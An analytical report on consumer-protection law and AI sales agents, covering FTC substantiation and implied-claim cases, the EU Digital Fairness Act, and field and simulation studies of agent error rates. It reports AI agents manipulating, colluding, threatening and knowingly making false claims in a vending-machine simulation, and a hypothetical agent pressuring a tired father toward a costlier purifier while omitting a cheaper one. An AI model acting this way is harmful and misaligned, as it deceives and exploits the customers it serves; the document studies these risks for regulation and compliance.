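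The company has evidence for every claim in that conversation. But the agent chose which true facts to give, didn't mention a cheaper option, pressed a tired man to hurry, and based its appeal on what he had just revealed. The fourth view holds that this kind of selling is the greater danger.

Three sources express the worry behind this view. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), from the CMA, the UK regulator, warns that AI agents may steer people towards products that are "more profitable but less suited to their needs". *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, from the European consumer organisation BEUC, quotes its head, Agustín Reyna, who wants "clear redlines" against websites that exploit people's vulnerabilities. Krook's *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that a chatbot can harm someone "even if a user knows they are interacting with an AI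 system". Reyna was talking about websites and Krook about therapy chatbots, and none of the three discusses the reasonable-basis rule. They also give no figures showing that manipulation costs shoppers more than false claims do, so calling it the "main" harm is a judgment.

The problem is probably worse with an agent than with an advertisement. An agent chooses which facts to give after the customer has described the room, the budget and the bad night, whereas an advertiser chooses one set of facts for everybody in advance. The father also has no way of knowing what the agent told other customers. The CMA thinks the risk is greatest when businesses optimise agents for sales or engagement, and that more precise personalisation would make steering harder for consumers to notice.

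Training can produce this behaviour without anyone planning it. Even under a ban like Javo's on claims that aren't in the catalogue, two permitted replies can differ in which catalogue facts they include and when. If leaving out the cheaper model sells more of the expensive one, sales training like Javo's could reinforce that omission.

### Manipulation among vending-machine agents

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) counts manipulation separately from false claims. It defines a false claim as one that the records or the message itself contradicts. Manipulation is gaining an unfair advantage through unequal power, psychological pressure, or framing that misleads without being demonstrably false.

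The researchers studied Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents, usually four at a time, run competing vending-machine businesses at one location for a simulated year. Each agent starts with $500, buys stock, sets prices and can email its rivals. The instructions told the agents to run their businesses profitably and contained nothing for or against deception or collusion. The researchers analysed 2,583 emails from 20 runs involving 13 models.

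A language model first sorted each email into a category. It then extracted claims about matters such as prices, stock and past payments, and ordinary software compared these with the simulator's log. Finally, the model checked summaries of the sender's reasoning for signs of intent.

The process flagged 325 emails (12.6%) as misaligned, the researchers' term for emails containing false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats. Of these, 211 contained a false claim. The other 114, from 17 of the 20 runs, fell into the other three categories. Collusion made up about 21% of all flagged emails, which leaves roughly 45 for manipulation and threats together, or under 2% of all emails.

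That number is probably too low. An email that both manipulated its reader and made a materially false claim counted only as a false claim. In a check against 50 emails labelled by one researcher, the sorting model also missed three of the seven that the researcher considered misaligned.

Even so, false claims were almost twice as common in this simulation as everything else combined, so the counts are not evidence that manipulation was the main problem. A better argument for the fourth view is that the two kinds of conduct appeared under different conditions. When a sender's stock was in its lowest quarter, the odds of a manipulative email were about 8.6 times as high, while the odds of a false claim hardly changed. Li and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and the 95% confidence interval for manipulation runs from 2.6 to 39. If sales agents behave similarly, a deployer that eliminates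 false claims can't assume it has also dealt with manipulation.

The reasoning summaries support the same conclusion. In 69 emails that had passed both the sorting and the fact check, the sender's reasoning showed that it was knowingly misrepresenting something. A reviewer who checked only the wording would have cleared all of them.

These agents were dealing with one another rather than with human shoppers, who may be easier or harder to pressure than a rival vending business. Most deployers would also give a sales agent some instructions about conduct. The study is therefore evidence that agents told only to make money sometimes manipulate without being asked, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens in online shops.

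### Omissions, unfairness and aggressive selling

Substantiation is only one part of consumer law, and other parts reach some of what happened to the father.

American deception law covers some omissions. If a reasonable customer would take the agent's recommendation to mean that no cheaper model would do, the agent has made an implied claim, and the company needs evidence for it. Silence that creates no false impression is harder to challenge as deception. In *International Harvester* (1984), a case about tractors that could spray hot fuel at their drivers, the FTC found the manufacturer's failure to warn unfair but not deceptive.

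The FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness gives examples close to this case: sellers who withhold important price or performance information that buyers need to compare products, and sellers who exert undue influence over highly susceptible people, such as by offering fraudulent cures to cancer patients. Under the statement, a small loss can also count as a substantial injury if it affects many people, so $180 each from thousands of parents could be enough.

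The FTC would have more trouble showing that the father could not reasonably have avoided the loss, which the unfairness test also requires. If the smaller purifier was one click away on the same website, the company would say that he could have looked. That argument would be weaker if the chat were the only way to see the range. If he had asked for the cheapest suitable model and the agent had still named the $300 one, the FTC could charge deception instead.

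European law deals with pressure more directly. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, prohibits misleading omissions and aggressive practices. A misleading omission leaves out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, and is likely to lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The father has an argument under this rule, though shops do not generally have to point every customer to their cheapest product.

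A practice is aggressive if it significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence. Courts consider its timing and persistence, and whether the trader exploited a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. A single accurate remark about stock, even at two in the morning, probably doesn't meet this test. Repeated messages that play on fears for the baby's safety would come much closer.

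The directive also requires the trader to be aware of the circumstance it exploits, and the father told only a piece of software about his two nights without sleep. A company that is responsible for everything its agent says should arguably also be treated as knowing what the agent is told. A deployer could object that no person at the company knew, but that objection would be weak if the system had stored the detail and used it to choose the next message.

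The UK's CMA considers it likely unlawful for an AI agent to steer, pressure or mislead consumers in ways that harm their economic interests. It adds that recent investigations, some into false urgency claims, show that the law already covers how businesses design systems to influence behaviour, as well as what they say. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) notes that the CMA's new direct powers to enforce consumer law also cover AI agents' conduct. The CMA could therefore ask what the purifier company trained its agent to maximise, even if every sentence in the transcripts was true.

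The CMA's paper also includes an invented example of an agent that shops and manages money for a consumer. One safeguard it suggests is training the agent to disclose its limitations, incentives and affiliations. For the purifier agent, that might mean telling customers that it recommends only the company's own products and, if the company has set it up to favour the larger model, telling them that too. Few companies would want to disclose that preference, which might discourage them from building it into the agent.

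### The Digital Fairness Act

The EU plans to replace the 2005 directive. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November, is a proposal for a regulation, which would apply in every member state without national legislation. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council had not taken positions on it by mid-November. The proposed rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, so the directive still applies for now.

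Article 10 of the proposal would prohibit traders from designing, organising or operating online interfaces in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". It would cover any trader with an online interface, including the purifier company, whereas the EU's existing ban on manipulative interfaces, in the Digital Services Act, applies only to online platforms. A chat window is plausibly an interface, but it is less clear whether a sentence the agent improvises there is part of how the company designs or operates it.

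The proposal would also change who counts as vulnerable. The directive refers to mental or physical infirmity, age and credulity. The new wording adds any specific misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, read this as recognising that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. The new wording would cover the father, a healthy adult having a bad week, if a court thought his situation grave enough.

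The proposal is narrower on tailored appeals. Article 12 would ban advertising targeted through profiling if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or if the targeting uses sensitive personal data such as health information. A company that recorded a child's asthma from a chat and later used it to target advertisements at the parent might well break this rule, but an agent that merely answered the parent's question about asthma probably would not. The Commission's impact assessment preferred a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that Article 12 does not contain it. Exhaustion is not obviously health data, so the article would help the father little.

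The proposal addresses AI agents, but *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) describes the ones it covers as acting on people's behalf, whereas a seller's agent acts for the seller. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal would protect consumers well when AI agents are involved.

Critics disagree about whether the Digital Fairness Act does too little or too much. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that it leaves too much of the work to users. CCIA, a technology industry group, argues in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026) that it duplicates existing EU law.

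### The reply from defenders of substantiation

Defenders of the reasonable-basis rule can agree that the agent treated the father badly and still deny that this counts against the rule. The FTC wrote the rule only for objective claims, and unfairness law covers some other kinds of persuasion.

They can add that a rule about evidence is much easier to apply. An investigator who wants to know whether the company had a test for a 40 m² room can ask for the report. Deciding whether the agent manipulated the father is harder. By the earlier formula, the larger purifier would remove 95% of the smoke particles from his nursery in about 15 minutes instead of 30, and some parents would gladly pay $180 for that. Good salespeople also address a customer's particular worry. An agent that ignored what customers told it would be less manipulative but give worse advice.

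The vending-machine study supports this reply. Li and colleagues repeated their analysis with models from two other companies and recorded 472 disagreements between pairs of models about flagged emails. In 339 of these, one model had failed to pick out a claim that software could check. When both had picked out comparable claims, the software's verdicts differed only twice. The disagreements about interpretation were concentrated in manipulation, which the researchers describe as the only flagged category "defined without an external anchor".

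One of their own worked examples shows the difficulty. An agent notices that a rival's machine is empty and emails an offer of 20 cans of Coke at $3 each, mentioning that it paid $1 each. It says to take it or leave it, because the rival has no other way to restock in time. In their guide, the researchers classify the email as manipulation, partly because it presents a 200% markup as generous. But the sender disclosed its cost and hardly sounds generous. The most objectionable part is the claim that the rival has no other way to restock in time, which evidence could disprove. If a seller's agent made a similar claim to a shopper, the reasonable-basis rule would apply.

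Lawyers also have trouble defining manipulation. Krook observes that its meaning varies between medicine, politics and law, and that scholars still contest it. The law firm Goodwin (2025) complains that EU laws define manipulation in several, sometimes conflicting ways, so one regime may permit a subscription practice that another treats as manipulative.

These difficulties justify keeping the evidence rule, but they don't make the father's loss any smaller. They may also be less serious for AI sales agents than for human salespeople, because a company can run the same conversation many times and change one detail. It could simulate 1,000 customers who each want to clean a 10 m² room, and have half of them mention that they haven't slept. Lack of sleep has no bearing on which purifier suits the room. If the agent recommends the $300 model to a share *p*₁ of the tired customers and a share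 *p*₀ of the others, then

average extra cost of mentioning it = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × $180

If the shares were 70% and 40%, admitting to a bad night would cost a customer $54 on average. It is clear that the company should fix this, even without a definition of manipulation.

An agent that pushed the larger model equally hard on everyone would pass the test. To catch that, the company would also have to count how often the agent mentions the smaller purifier to customers whose needs it meets. A regulator could ask for that number too, but would need to decide how often is enough.

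## What the customer is told: express and implied claims in conversation

A seller must have evidence for each claim before its agent makes it, whether the agent states the claim or implies it. The more claims a conversation implies, the more evidence the seller needs beforehand.

All four views depend on how much an agent's words are taken to imply. If the seller is responsible for everything its agent says, finding more implied claims in the agent's words makes that responsibility much heavier. A company that relies on testing has to decide what to count, since an agent that rarely misstates a fact may still often imply things the company has no evidence for. Supporters of limited liability have the most to lose from strained readings, which could make almost any helpful answer risky. The argument that substantiation misses the main harm is weaker if a recommendation often counts as a claim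 about the alternatives, because the substantiation requirement then covers some of the steering.

### How the FTC finds an implied claim

The FTC can prove that a seller made an express claim from the words alone. Implied claims range from those that nearly restate an express claim to hints that few people would notice. The FTC's *Building a Record on Advertising Meaning and Substantiation* (2002) describes how the agency proves that a seller made them.

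FTC lawyers begin by analyzing the communication itself, which they call facial analysis. They consider the words, sounds and pictures together and argue in a legal brief what a reasonable customer would understand from the whole. They need no witness, and this method settles the vast majority of cases. Listerine's label, for example, put "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly before a line about bad breath, colds and sore throats. The FTC concluded that the placement implied the mouthwash could cure or prevent colds because it killed germs. In a chat, the customer's question and the agent's answer appear next to each other in the same way.

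If the text leaves the meaning uncertain, the FTC looks for outside evidence. The company's marketing plans may show what it meant to convey. The strongest outside evidence is a copy test, a survey in which people see an advertisement and answer questions about its message. An expert in marketing or consumer behaviour can also testify, if research or recognised marketing principles support the opinion. For spoken claims, the agency often relies on customers' testimony. An improvised claim has no marketing plan behind it, but the agent's instructions may also show what the company meant to convey. For example, an instruction to "reassure parents who mention asthma" would suggest that the company meant to make a claim about asthma.

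The seller is responsible only for reasonable interpretations of a claim. An interpretation can be reasonable even if most customers do not share it, because the FTC considers a practice deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers". The FTC's policy statement sets no percentage for a significant minority, and the FTC acknowledged in 1984 that its commissioners differed over how to interpret claims.

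Still, the agency cannot always assume that customers hold a belief. In *Leonard Porter*, its staff accused sellers in Alaska of letting buyers think that Alaska Natives had made unmarked craft goods by hand. The commissioners dismissed the complaint because the staff had not shown that buyers assumed this, and the goods' appearance did not prove it.

### Kraft and the calcium in cheese slices

In the early 1980s Kraft began losing customers to cheaper imitation cheese slices. It responded with a television advertisement in which a mother explained that imitation slices "use hardly any milk" but "Kraft has five ounces per slice". She added, "So her little bones get calcium they need to grow," while milk filled a glass to a five-ounce mark. Kraft did use five ounces of milk to make each slice, but about 30% of the calcium was lost in processing.

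As Judge Flaum explained in *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1992), the FTC found that Kraft's ads implied that a cheese slice contained as much calcium as five ounces of milk, and more than most imitation slices. Both claims were false. A slice had 70% of the milk's calcium, and most imitation slices had about as much calcium as Kraft's. The FTC inferred the milk claim from the word "has", the repeated five-ounce figure, the picture of the glass, and the word "so", which tied the milk to the calcium. Kraft later changed "has" to "is made from" and disclosed the 70% figure in small print, but the FTC's administrative judge found these changes too confusing and inconspicuous to correct the impression.

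A second advertisement praised the calcium in Kraft's slices without mentioning imitations. The commission's own judge found that it also implied the slices were superior to imitations, but the commissioners disagreed because the advertisement made no comparison and the outside evidence did not support that reading.

Kraft argued on appeal that the FTC should need outside evidence, such as a survey, before finding any implied claim. It said that most commissioners had little experience of advertising and would tend to see whatever claims the complaint named. It added that courts generally demand such evidence when one company sues another over misleading advertising. The Seventh Circuit disagreed, holding that the FTC may rely on its own reasoning when an implied claim is "reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement", though it may not go on "a fishing expedition" for barely imaginable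 ones.

Flaum conceded that, as a matter of policy, commentators had made a compelling case for using outside evidence as a general rule. Stolle (1995) proposed in *The FTC's Reliance on Extrinsic Evidence in Cases of Deceptive Advertising* that the FTC address the problem through interpretive rulemaking.

Kraft also argued that the calcium claim did not matter to consumers. In its survey, only 1.7% of respondents said they would stop buying the slices if they learned about the lost calcium. But the court upheld the FTC's finding that the claim did matter. In other Kraft surveys, 71% had called calcium an extremely or very important reason for buying the slices, and the company had kept running the advertisements after warnings from a television network, its own advertising agency and a consumer group. A deployer that keeps using a popular answer after its staff have questioned it would give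 the FTC similar evidence.

A language model can easily make the same kind of link. In "It captures fine particles, so your son can breathe easily at night," the word "so" joins a tested fact to an untested benefit.

### POM Wonderful and the pomegranate studies

POM Wonderful had better evidence than most sellers of health products, but it cited that evidence selectively in its advertisements from 2003 to 2010. It had spent more than $35 million on pomegranate research, as Judge Srinivasan described in *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC* (2015). One small study compared ten patients with narrowed arteries who drank the juice with nine who did not, and reported a reduction of up to 30% in a measure of arterial plaque. Two larger randomised trials, with 73 and 289 patients, found no statistically significant difference. POM continued to advertise the 30% figure without mentioning the larger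 trials.

The FTC found that 36 advertisements and promotional items implied that POM's products could treat or reduce the risk of heart disease, prostate cancer or erectile dysfunction, and that 34 of these also implied that clinical studies had proved it. A 2010 magazine advertisement had called the studies "preliminary" and "initial" and their results "promising". The agency concluded that at least a significant minority of reasonable readers would still infer the disease claims, because these adjectives did little to qualify an otherwise glowing description of the results. The D.C. Circuit upheld these findings.

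The court also accepted expert evidence that such claims needed at least one randomised, controlled trial in humans. A company that cannot afford a trial can make a weaker claim and tell customers plainly how limited the research is. Mentioning a study does not always amount to claiming scientific proof. The purifier agent can safely report the smoke test if it gives the size of the room, the time taken and what the test did not measure.

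POM's free-speech challenge succeeded only in part. The court upheld the finding that POM had broken the law, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. But the FTC's order also barred POM from claiming that any of its products treats or prevents a disease unless it had at least two randomised trials, and the court reduced that to one. It reasoned that a blanket requirement of two could keep useful, truthful information from customers even when one excellent trial had convinced every expert. The court left the FTC free to require two trials where the agency could justify doing so.

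In its petition for a rehearing, POM Wonderful (2015) objected that the FTC was claiming power over important health advertising "because some consumers might infer far broader, unqualified claims". This objection is somewhat stronger for an AI sales agent, because POM could have surveyed readers before it printed anything, but a deployer cannot survey customers about a sentence its agent has not yet written. But an agent, unlike a magazine page, can easily respond to a customer's misunderstanding by adding "we have not tested it for asthma".

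### A question that changes the answer

Suppose a customer asks whether the purifier will help her son's asthma, and the agent replies, "Many parents tell us they sleep better."

On a poster, the sentence about parents sleeping better would be vague. They might sleep better because the machine is quiet, because it hums, or because buying it has eased their minds. Few of these readings make sense as a reply to the mother's question. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that listeners assume a reply is relevant and look for a meaning that makes it so. Here the obvious meaning is that the purifier eases children's asthma at night, so they cough less and their parents can sleep, which makes the agent's reply an implied health claim.

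The FTC could probably establish this from the transcript alone, as it did with the Listerine label. In their health guidance, FTC staff give the example of a supplement advertised as helping to maintain "a healthy nose and throat during the winter season". They think the phrase likely conveys that the product prevents colds, even without a suggestive product name or pictures of people sneezing.

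The reply also expressly claims that many parents have told the company they sleep better. Because it answers the mother's question, it implies that those parents have children with asthma and that she can expect a similar result. The company needs records of what parents reported. If the agent invented those reports, the statement is false.

Good records would not support the health claim. FTC staff advise that customers' experiences, including surveys of them, are never enough to show what a health product does. In their example, a supplement seller accurately reported a survey in which more than 75% of customers said they had noticed better memory, but the seller still lacked evidence that the supplement worked. Similarly, 600 letters from well-rested parents would not show that the purifier had any effect on asthma.

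The same reply needs different evidence after different questions:

| The customer asks | The reply conveys | Evidence the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Whether parents like the purifier | Many parents have reported sleeping better | Records of those reports |
| Whether it is quiet enough for a bedroom | It will not keep people awake | Those records and a noise measurement |
| Whether it will help a son with asthma | It eases a child's asthma at night | Those records and clinical evidence in people |

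The FTC considers the whole transaction, including the mother's question, even though she was the one who introduced the subject of asthma. Some customers would read carefully enough to notice that the agent had avoided answering, but the FTC does not need most customers to take the reply as a yes.

### A mistaken assumption left uncorrected

Another customer writes that she is glad the purifier removes smoke, since that means it will clear the paint fumes from her nursery too. She then asks what colours it comes in. The agent correctly replies white and grey.

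The company's test counted particles, but paint fumes are gases, so she may be about to buy a machine that will not do what she wants. Her mistake is reasonable because some purifiers do have filters for gases. But the agent said nothing false, and the FTC does not treat every omission as deceptive, even when the missing information would help the customer.

A seller can mislead buyers by staying silent when the circumstances of a sale lead them to assume something false. In *Peacock Buick*, a dealer sold late-model used cars without revealing how previous owners had used them. The FTC held that when such a car costs nearly as much as a new one, some buyers will assume that nobody has used it in a way that substantially reduces its value. The dealer therefore had to disclose any such use, even if it had made no false statement.

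The used-car case is only a partial precedent, because the price and setting created the buyers' assumption, whereas this customer already had hers. A seller surely does not have to correct everything a customer believes, but this customer told the agent why she was buying, her reason concerned what the product does, and the agent answered as if the reason were sound. Because she wrote her assumption down, her message also provides the proof that the FTC's staff lacked in the Alaskan case. The FTC presumes that an omission matters if the seller "knew, or should have known" that an ordinary customer would need the information. Her message was in the company's own chat system, so the company would have to argue that it should not have known about her assumption.

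Researchers have begun to test how language models handle such messages. *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?* (2025) presents models with questions that assume a false claim is true, some in the form of personal stories. The researchers score each answer on a five-point scale, and an answer that questions the claim without debunking it gets only a middling score. The purifier agent would score about the same if it suggested checking whether the device handles fumes. That would be better than silence, but the company already knows it has no evidence that the device does, so the agent should tell her. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that language models respond to users' factual errors ambiguously and ineffectively, so cases like this are a practical concern.

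### True sentences that mislead together

Early in a conversation, the agent tells a customer with a 20 m² bedroom that the purifier removed 95% of smoke particles from a room that size in 30 minutes. Twelve messages later, he asks whether he could sleep next to it. The agent replies, "On its lowest setting, it is quieter than a whisper."

Assume that the company has measured the noise and that the sentence is true. It even includes the necessary qualification about the setting. But the smoke test took place with the fan at full speed, and the customer may now expect 95% of the smoke to disappear in half an hour while he sleeps in near silence. If the lowest setting moves a fifth as much air, the earlier formula gives

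share left after 30 minutes = 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55

so the purifier would remove only about 45% of the particles. It would need two and a half hours to reach 95%.

A reviewer who checked each sentence against the substantiation file would approve both. But the FTC looks at the overall impression and, quoting a court, considers "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". As in *Kraft*, true statements combine to convey something false. The cheese advertisement placed those statements a few seconds apart, but a chat may separate them by twenty minutes or several visits.

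How far back the context should extend depends on the customer's memory, not the agent's. If the agent has stored a remark from March that the customer has forgotten by June, the remark no longer affects what he understands. He may also remember the 95% figure from an earlier visit that the agent can no longer access, so the agent cannot tell that its sentence about noise needs another qualification. A deployer can reduce this risk by having the agent restate the conditions whenever it discusses performance, though this makes its answers longer.

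### The reasonable customer when the audience is one person

An advertisement reaches thousands of people, so the FTC can ask what a significant minority of them would understand it to mean. A chat has one reader, and the agent may have information about his budget, the size of his rooms and his son's diagnosis.

The nearest guidance concerns targeted groups. The FTC judges a message aimed at a group by its effect on a reasonable member of that group. It lists children, the elderly and the terminally ill only as examples, because whether any group counts as a special audience depends on the facts. In a land-sales case, it considered the buyers' sophistication and understanding when it assessed what salespeople had told them.

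For a chat, this suggests asking what a reasonable person in the customer's situation would understand after the same conversation. In the mother's case, that person is a reasonable parent of a child with asthma who has just asked whether the purifier will help. An ordinary visitor to the website is the wrong standard because that visitor did not ask her question. Her own understanding is not quite the right standard either, because she might misread a clear answer. The "significant minority" is then part of an imagined group of parents who have all had her conversation.

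Knowing who the customer is can also help the seller. The FTC judges drug advertising aimed at doctors by what doctors know. If a customer says she is a lung specialist, the agent can probably cite the particle test without explaining that it measured nothing about asthma. But the agent cannot verify her claim, so a deployer that relaxed its safeguards for anyone claiming to be a doctor would be taking a risk.

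Materiality is harder to judge when a customer has an unusual preference. Suppose a customer tells the agent that he will buy only a purifier made in Canada, because his late father worked in a factory there. A false answer about where the device was made could still be material, even though few other buyers would care. The FTC's statement cites a legal treatise under which a fact is also material if the speaker knows that the listener, "because of his or her own peculiarities", is likely to consider it important. Here, the customer has told the agent that it is important to him. The passage appears in a footnote and concerns what matters to a customer, not how he interprets words.

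Holding the seller responsible for an unusual interpretation that the customer has revealed would be a larger step. A customer might write that he takes "removes particles" to mean "cures asthma". Most people would not read the phrase that way, and a strict lawyer would compare him to someone who thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But the agent could correct him in one sentence, whereas an advertiser cannot correct each confused reader separately. If the agent keeps repeating "removes particles" to him, the company's position looks much worse. The fairest rule would probably excuse the seller for misunderstandings the agent had no reason to notice, but not for those the customer had plainly stated.

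### Testing transcripts on customers

A researcher can test the reply about sleep by recruiting parents of children with asthma who are thinking of buying a purifier and randomly dividing them into two groups. One group reads the actual conversation, and the other reads a control version in which the agent answers, "I can't advise on health." Parents in both groups first explain in their own words what the agent told the customer, then answer a closed question about whether the agent suggested that the purifier helps with asthma, that it doesn't, or neither.

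The control matters because some parents will already believe that purifiers help, and others will guess. It should not contain a correction such as "we have no evidence that it helps", which could push the second group's answers below their starting point and exaggerate the effect of the original reply. With *n* people in each group, and shares *p*ₐ and *p*₀ who report the asthma claim after the actual and control versions,

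effect of the reply = *p*ₐ − *p*₀

margin of error = 1.96 × √[(*p*ₐ(1 − *p*ₐ) + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) / *n*]

If 46% of 200 parents report the claim after the actual conversation and 12% of 200 do so after the control, the effect is 34 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 8 points. That would be strong evidence that the conversation implied the claim.

Some of the FTC's experience with copy tests applies directly. People give more complete answers when questioned immediately after seeing a message than when questioned a day or more later. The sample must come from the right population, and the questions must not be leading. A flawed test can still count as evidence if it is reliable overall. Transcripts add another difficulty, because reading a stranger's chat is different from taking part in one. A more realistic study would give participants a shopping task and let them talk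 to the agent, though every conversation would then be different.

Cost is the main obstacle to copy testing. In 2002 the FTC estimated that a typical copy test for a common consumer product cost $20,000 to $50,000, excluding survey design. Online surveys may be cheaper than interviews in shopping malls, but no deployer could test every conversation. A deployer could instead group transcripts by question and type of answer, then test a few from each large or risky group. For example, one survey might cover thousands of exchanges in which a parent asked about asthma and the agent replied with a customer's story.

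A deployer could run such tests before release, using simulated conversations. The FTC's policy on homeopathic drugs, in the Federal Register (2016), for example, advises sellers to use consumer surveys to find out what their marketing conveys, because a notice that no scientific evidence supports a product may not overcome a claim that it works. A favourable survey would not protect the company completely. Kraft complained that an advertiser could test its advertisements, find no implied claim, and still lose when the commissioners read them differently. Under the court's ruling, this can still happen whenever the claim is reasonably clear from the words.

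### What an entailment check misses

An entailment check is an automated test of whether a statement follows from a source text. Suppose a customer feedback summary in the substantiation file records that many parents reported sleeping better. The agent's reply follows from that summary almost word for word, so it passes. The check never tests the asthma claim, because that claim comes from the reply and the customer's question together.

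A better model alone would not solve this if the system gives it only the sentence and the source. Models have also had trouble with implication itself. *Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues, 2025) found that leading entailment models and datasets handled implied conclusions poorly. Language models trained on the paper's new dataset of implied conclusions improved, including on other datasets and subjects.

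*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), a study of deception in written text, reports a related error. The model often labelled deceptive passages truthful on the grounds that their claims were factually accurate. A compliance tool that made the same error would approve the purifier agent's most misleading answers because nothing in them is false.

Explaining to a language model how implication works can help it understand implied meanings, though not consistently. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) compares ordinary prompts with prompts based on Grice's theory and on relevance theory, a later account of how listeners work out what a speaker means. The relevance-theory prompt raised one model's score on indirect speech from 0.80 to 0.90, but the Gricean prompt lowered another model's score on recognising deceit from 0.77 to 0.66.

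Newer models appear better at inferring what people will conclude from a message, which is the ability a deployer needs most. In *RCMN*, Yi (2026) defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence supports, whether or not the individual statements are true. Yi tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on public claims that had drawn the attention of professional fact-checkers. Given a claim and a short description of its context, the models could often infer what readers would conclude, but they were much worse at identifying how the message misled, particularly when it left something out.

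Those were public claims, many of them political, so the results may not carry over to a private conversation about air purifiers. They do suggest a more useful check, in which a model would read the whole conversation and write down what the customer is likely to conclude from the agent's draft. The system would then compare that conclusion with the substantiation file. For the reply about sleep, the model might write that the customer would conclude the purifier eases children's asthma at night. Nothing in the file supports this, so the system would hold the reply back.

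The problem would be harder for the model to detect in the conversation about noise, because it would have to connect two answers twelve messages apart. Even then, it could detect the problem only if someone had recorded in the file that the smoke test ran at full speed.

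## How often AI sales agents make unsupported claims

The second view depends most on the error rate, because a company can't excuse its agent's unsupported claims as rare if they are common. The rate also matters to supporters of limited liability, who warn that companies would otherwise withdraw useful agents. That warning is more plausible if errors are common and hard to prevent. The fourth view, that selling with true statements does more harm, would be harder to defend if agents often made things up. On the first view, the seller is responsible however rare the errors are, so the rate affects only how much that responsibility costs.

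Published rates of unsupported claims range from about one reply in 700 to more than half of all conversations. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers counted and how hard they pushed the agents to make a sale or save the company money.

### The rate on real websites

The best field evidence comes from Tannenbaum's trial of Javo. Tannenbaum randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to Javo, no agent or an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On 20 of the sites, visitors could also be assigned to the site's own human chat staff. The two AI agents had the same catalogue search, tools, output filter and basic instructions, but the GPT-5.2 agent also received general sales advice.

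Human auditors read 2,000 randomly chosen conversations from each AI agent, spread across websites and months, without knowing which agent was involved. They also read every conversation that an automated monitor had flagged or a visitor had complained about. They checked statements about products, prices, availability, delivery and policies against the site's data from the day of the conversation. In their guide, one example of an unsupported claim is a promise that a sofa ships in three days when the data give four to six weeks.

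In this trial, unsupported claims appeared in 0.15% of Javo's replies and 0.56% of GPT-5.2's. The agents shared almost everything except the model, so the model probably accounts for most of this nearly fourfold difference. Javo also turned 21.6% more of its conversations into orders, bookings or leads than GPT-5.2 did.

Tannenbaum, who runs the company behind Javo, recruited many of the websites through a network of clients and agencies. He doesn't claim that the results had independent statistical review. The auditors didn't know which agent they were reading, which reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove it. The GPT-5.2 version dates from April 2026, and newer models may do better.

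A regulator reading the same transcripts would probably find more unsupported claims than the auditors did. The auditors accepted unsupported claims that came from the catalogue, and they may have missed claims that the agent only implied. They counted false scarcity and invented popularity separately (0.01% of Javo's replies and 0.05% of GPT-5.2's), although a claim like "Most of our customers choose this one" also needs evidence. The trial also left out some of the hardest subjects: it excluded shops selling age-restricted goods, and the agents gave no product recommendations on financial advice sites. A purifier company whose customers ask about asthma should expect a higher rate of unsupported claims.

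The auditors may also have overcounted unsupported claims, because they would have marked a claim as unsupported if the seller had a test report supporting it but never put the report on its website.

The auditors also found three unauthorised offers by the GPT-5.2 agent, such as a discount the site did not allow, and none by Javo, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Finding none in 2,000 Javo conversations puts its rate below about 0.15% with 95% confidence, and a rate of 0.15% would still mean nearly 700 such offers across all of Javo's conversations. During the trial, monitoring for unauthorised discounts led to pauses on two websites, for five days in total.

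### From a rate to a number of claims

A small percentage of replies can still mean thousands of misinformed customers. A rough estimate is

unsupported claims = conversations × agent replies per conversation × share of replies with an unsupported claim

Tannenbaum reports a median of eight messages per conversation for Javo and six for GPT-5.2. If the agent wrote half of them, the trial produced roughly these totals in five months:

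| | Javo | GPT-5.2 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 452,000 | 459,500 |
| Agent replies per conversation | 4 | 3 |
| Replies with an unsupported claim | 0.15% | 0.56% |
| Estimated unsupported claims | 2,700 | 7,700 |
| Conversations per unsupported claim | 167 | 60 |

The calculation treats the median conversation as the average one, although a few very long conversations would raise the average. It also assumes that the audited conversations were typical, so the true rates are lower if the published ones include conversations that monitors or visitors had flagged. The true number of claims is higher if the auditors counted a reply with two unsupported claims only once.

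The audit was small for such rare events. At four replies per conversation, 0.15% corresponds to about 12 unsupported claims in 8,000 audited replies. Given sampling error, that count is consistent with a true total for Javo of about 1,400 to 4,700. For GPT-5.2, the range is 5,400 to 10,900. Both ranges should be somewhat wider, because errors on the same website are likely to be similar.

Javo's estimated rate is about 30 times the one in 5,000 that witnesses described in *Standard Distributors*, the encyclopedia case. The comparison makes the encyclopedia salesmen look better than they were, because auditors searched for Javo's errors, whereas the FTC had to find householders who remembered being misled. Still, a deployer could not cite that case to argue that one conversation in 167 is too few to matter.

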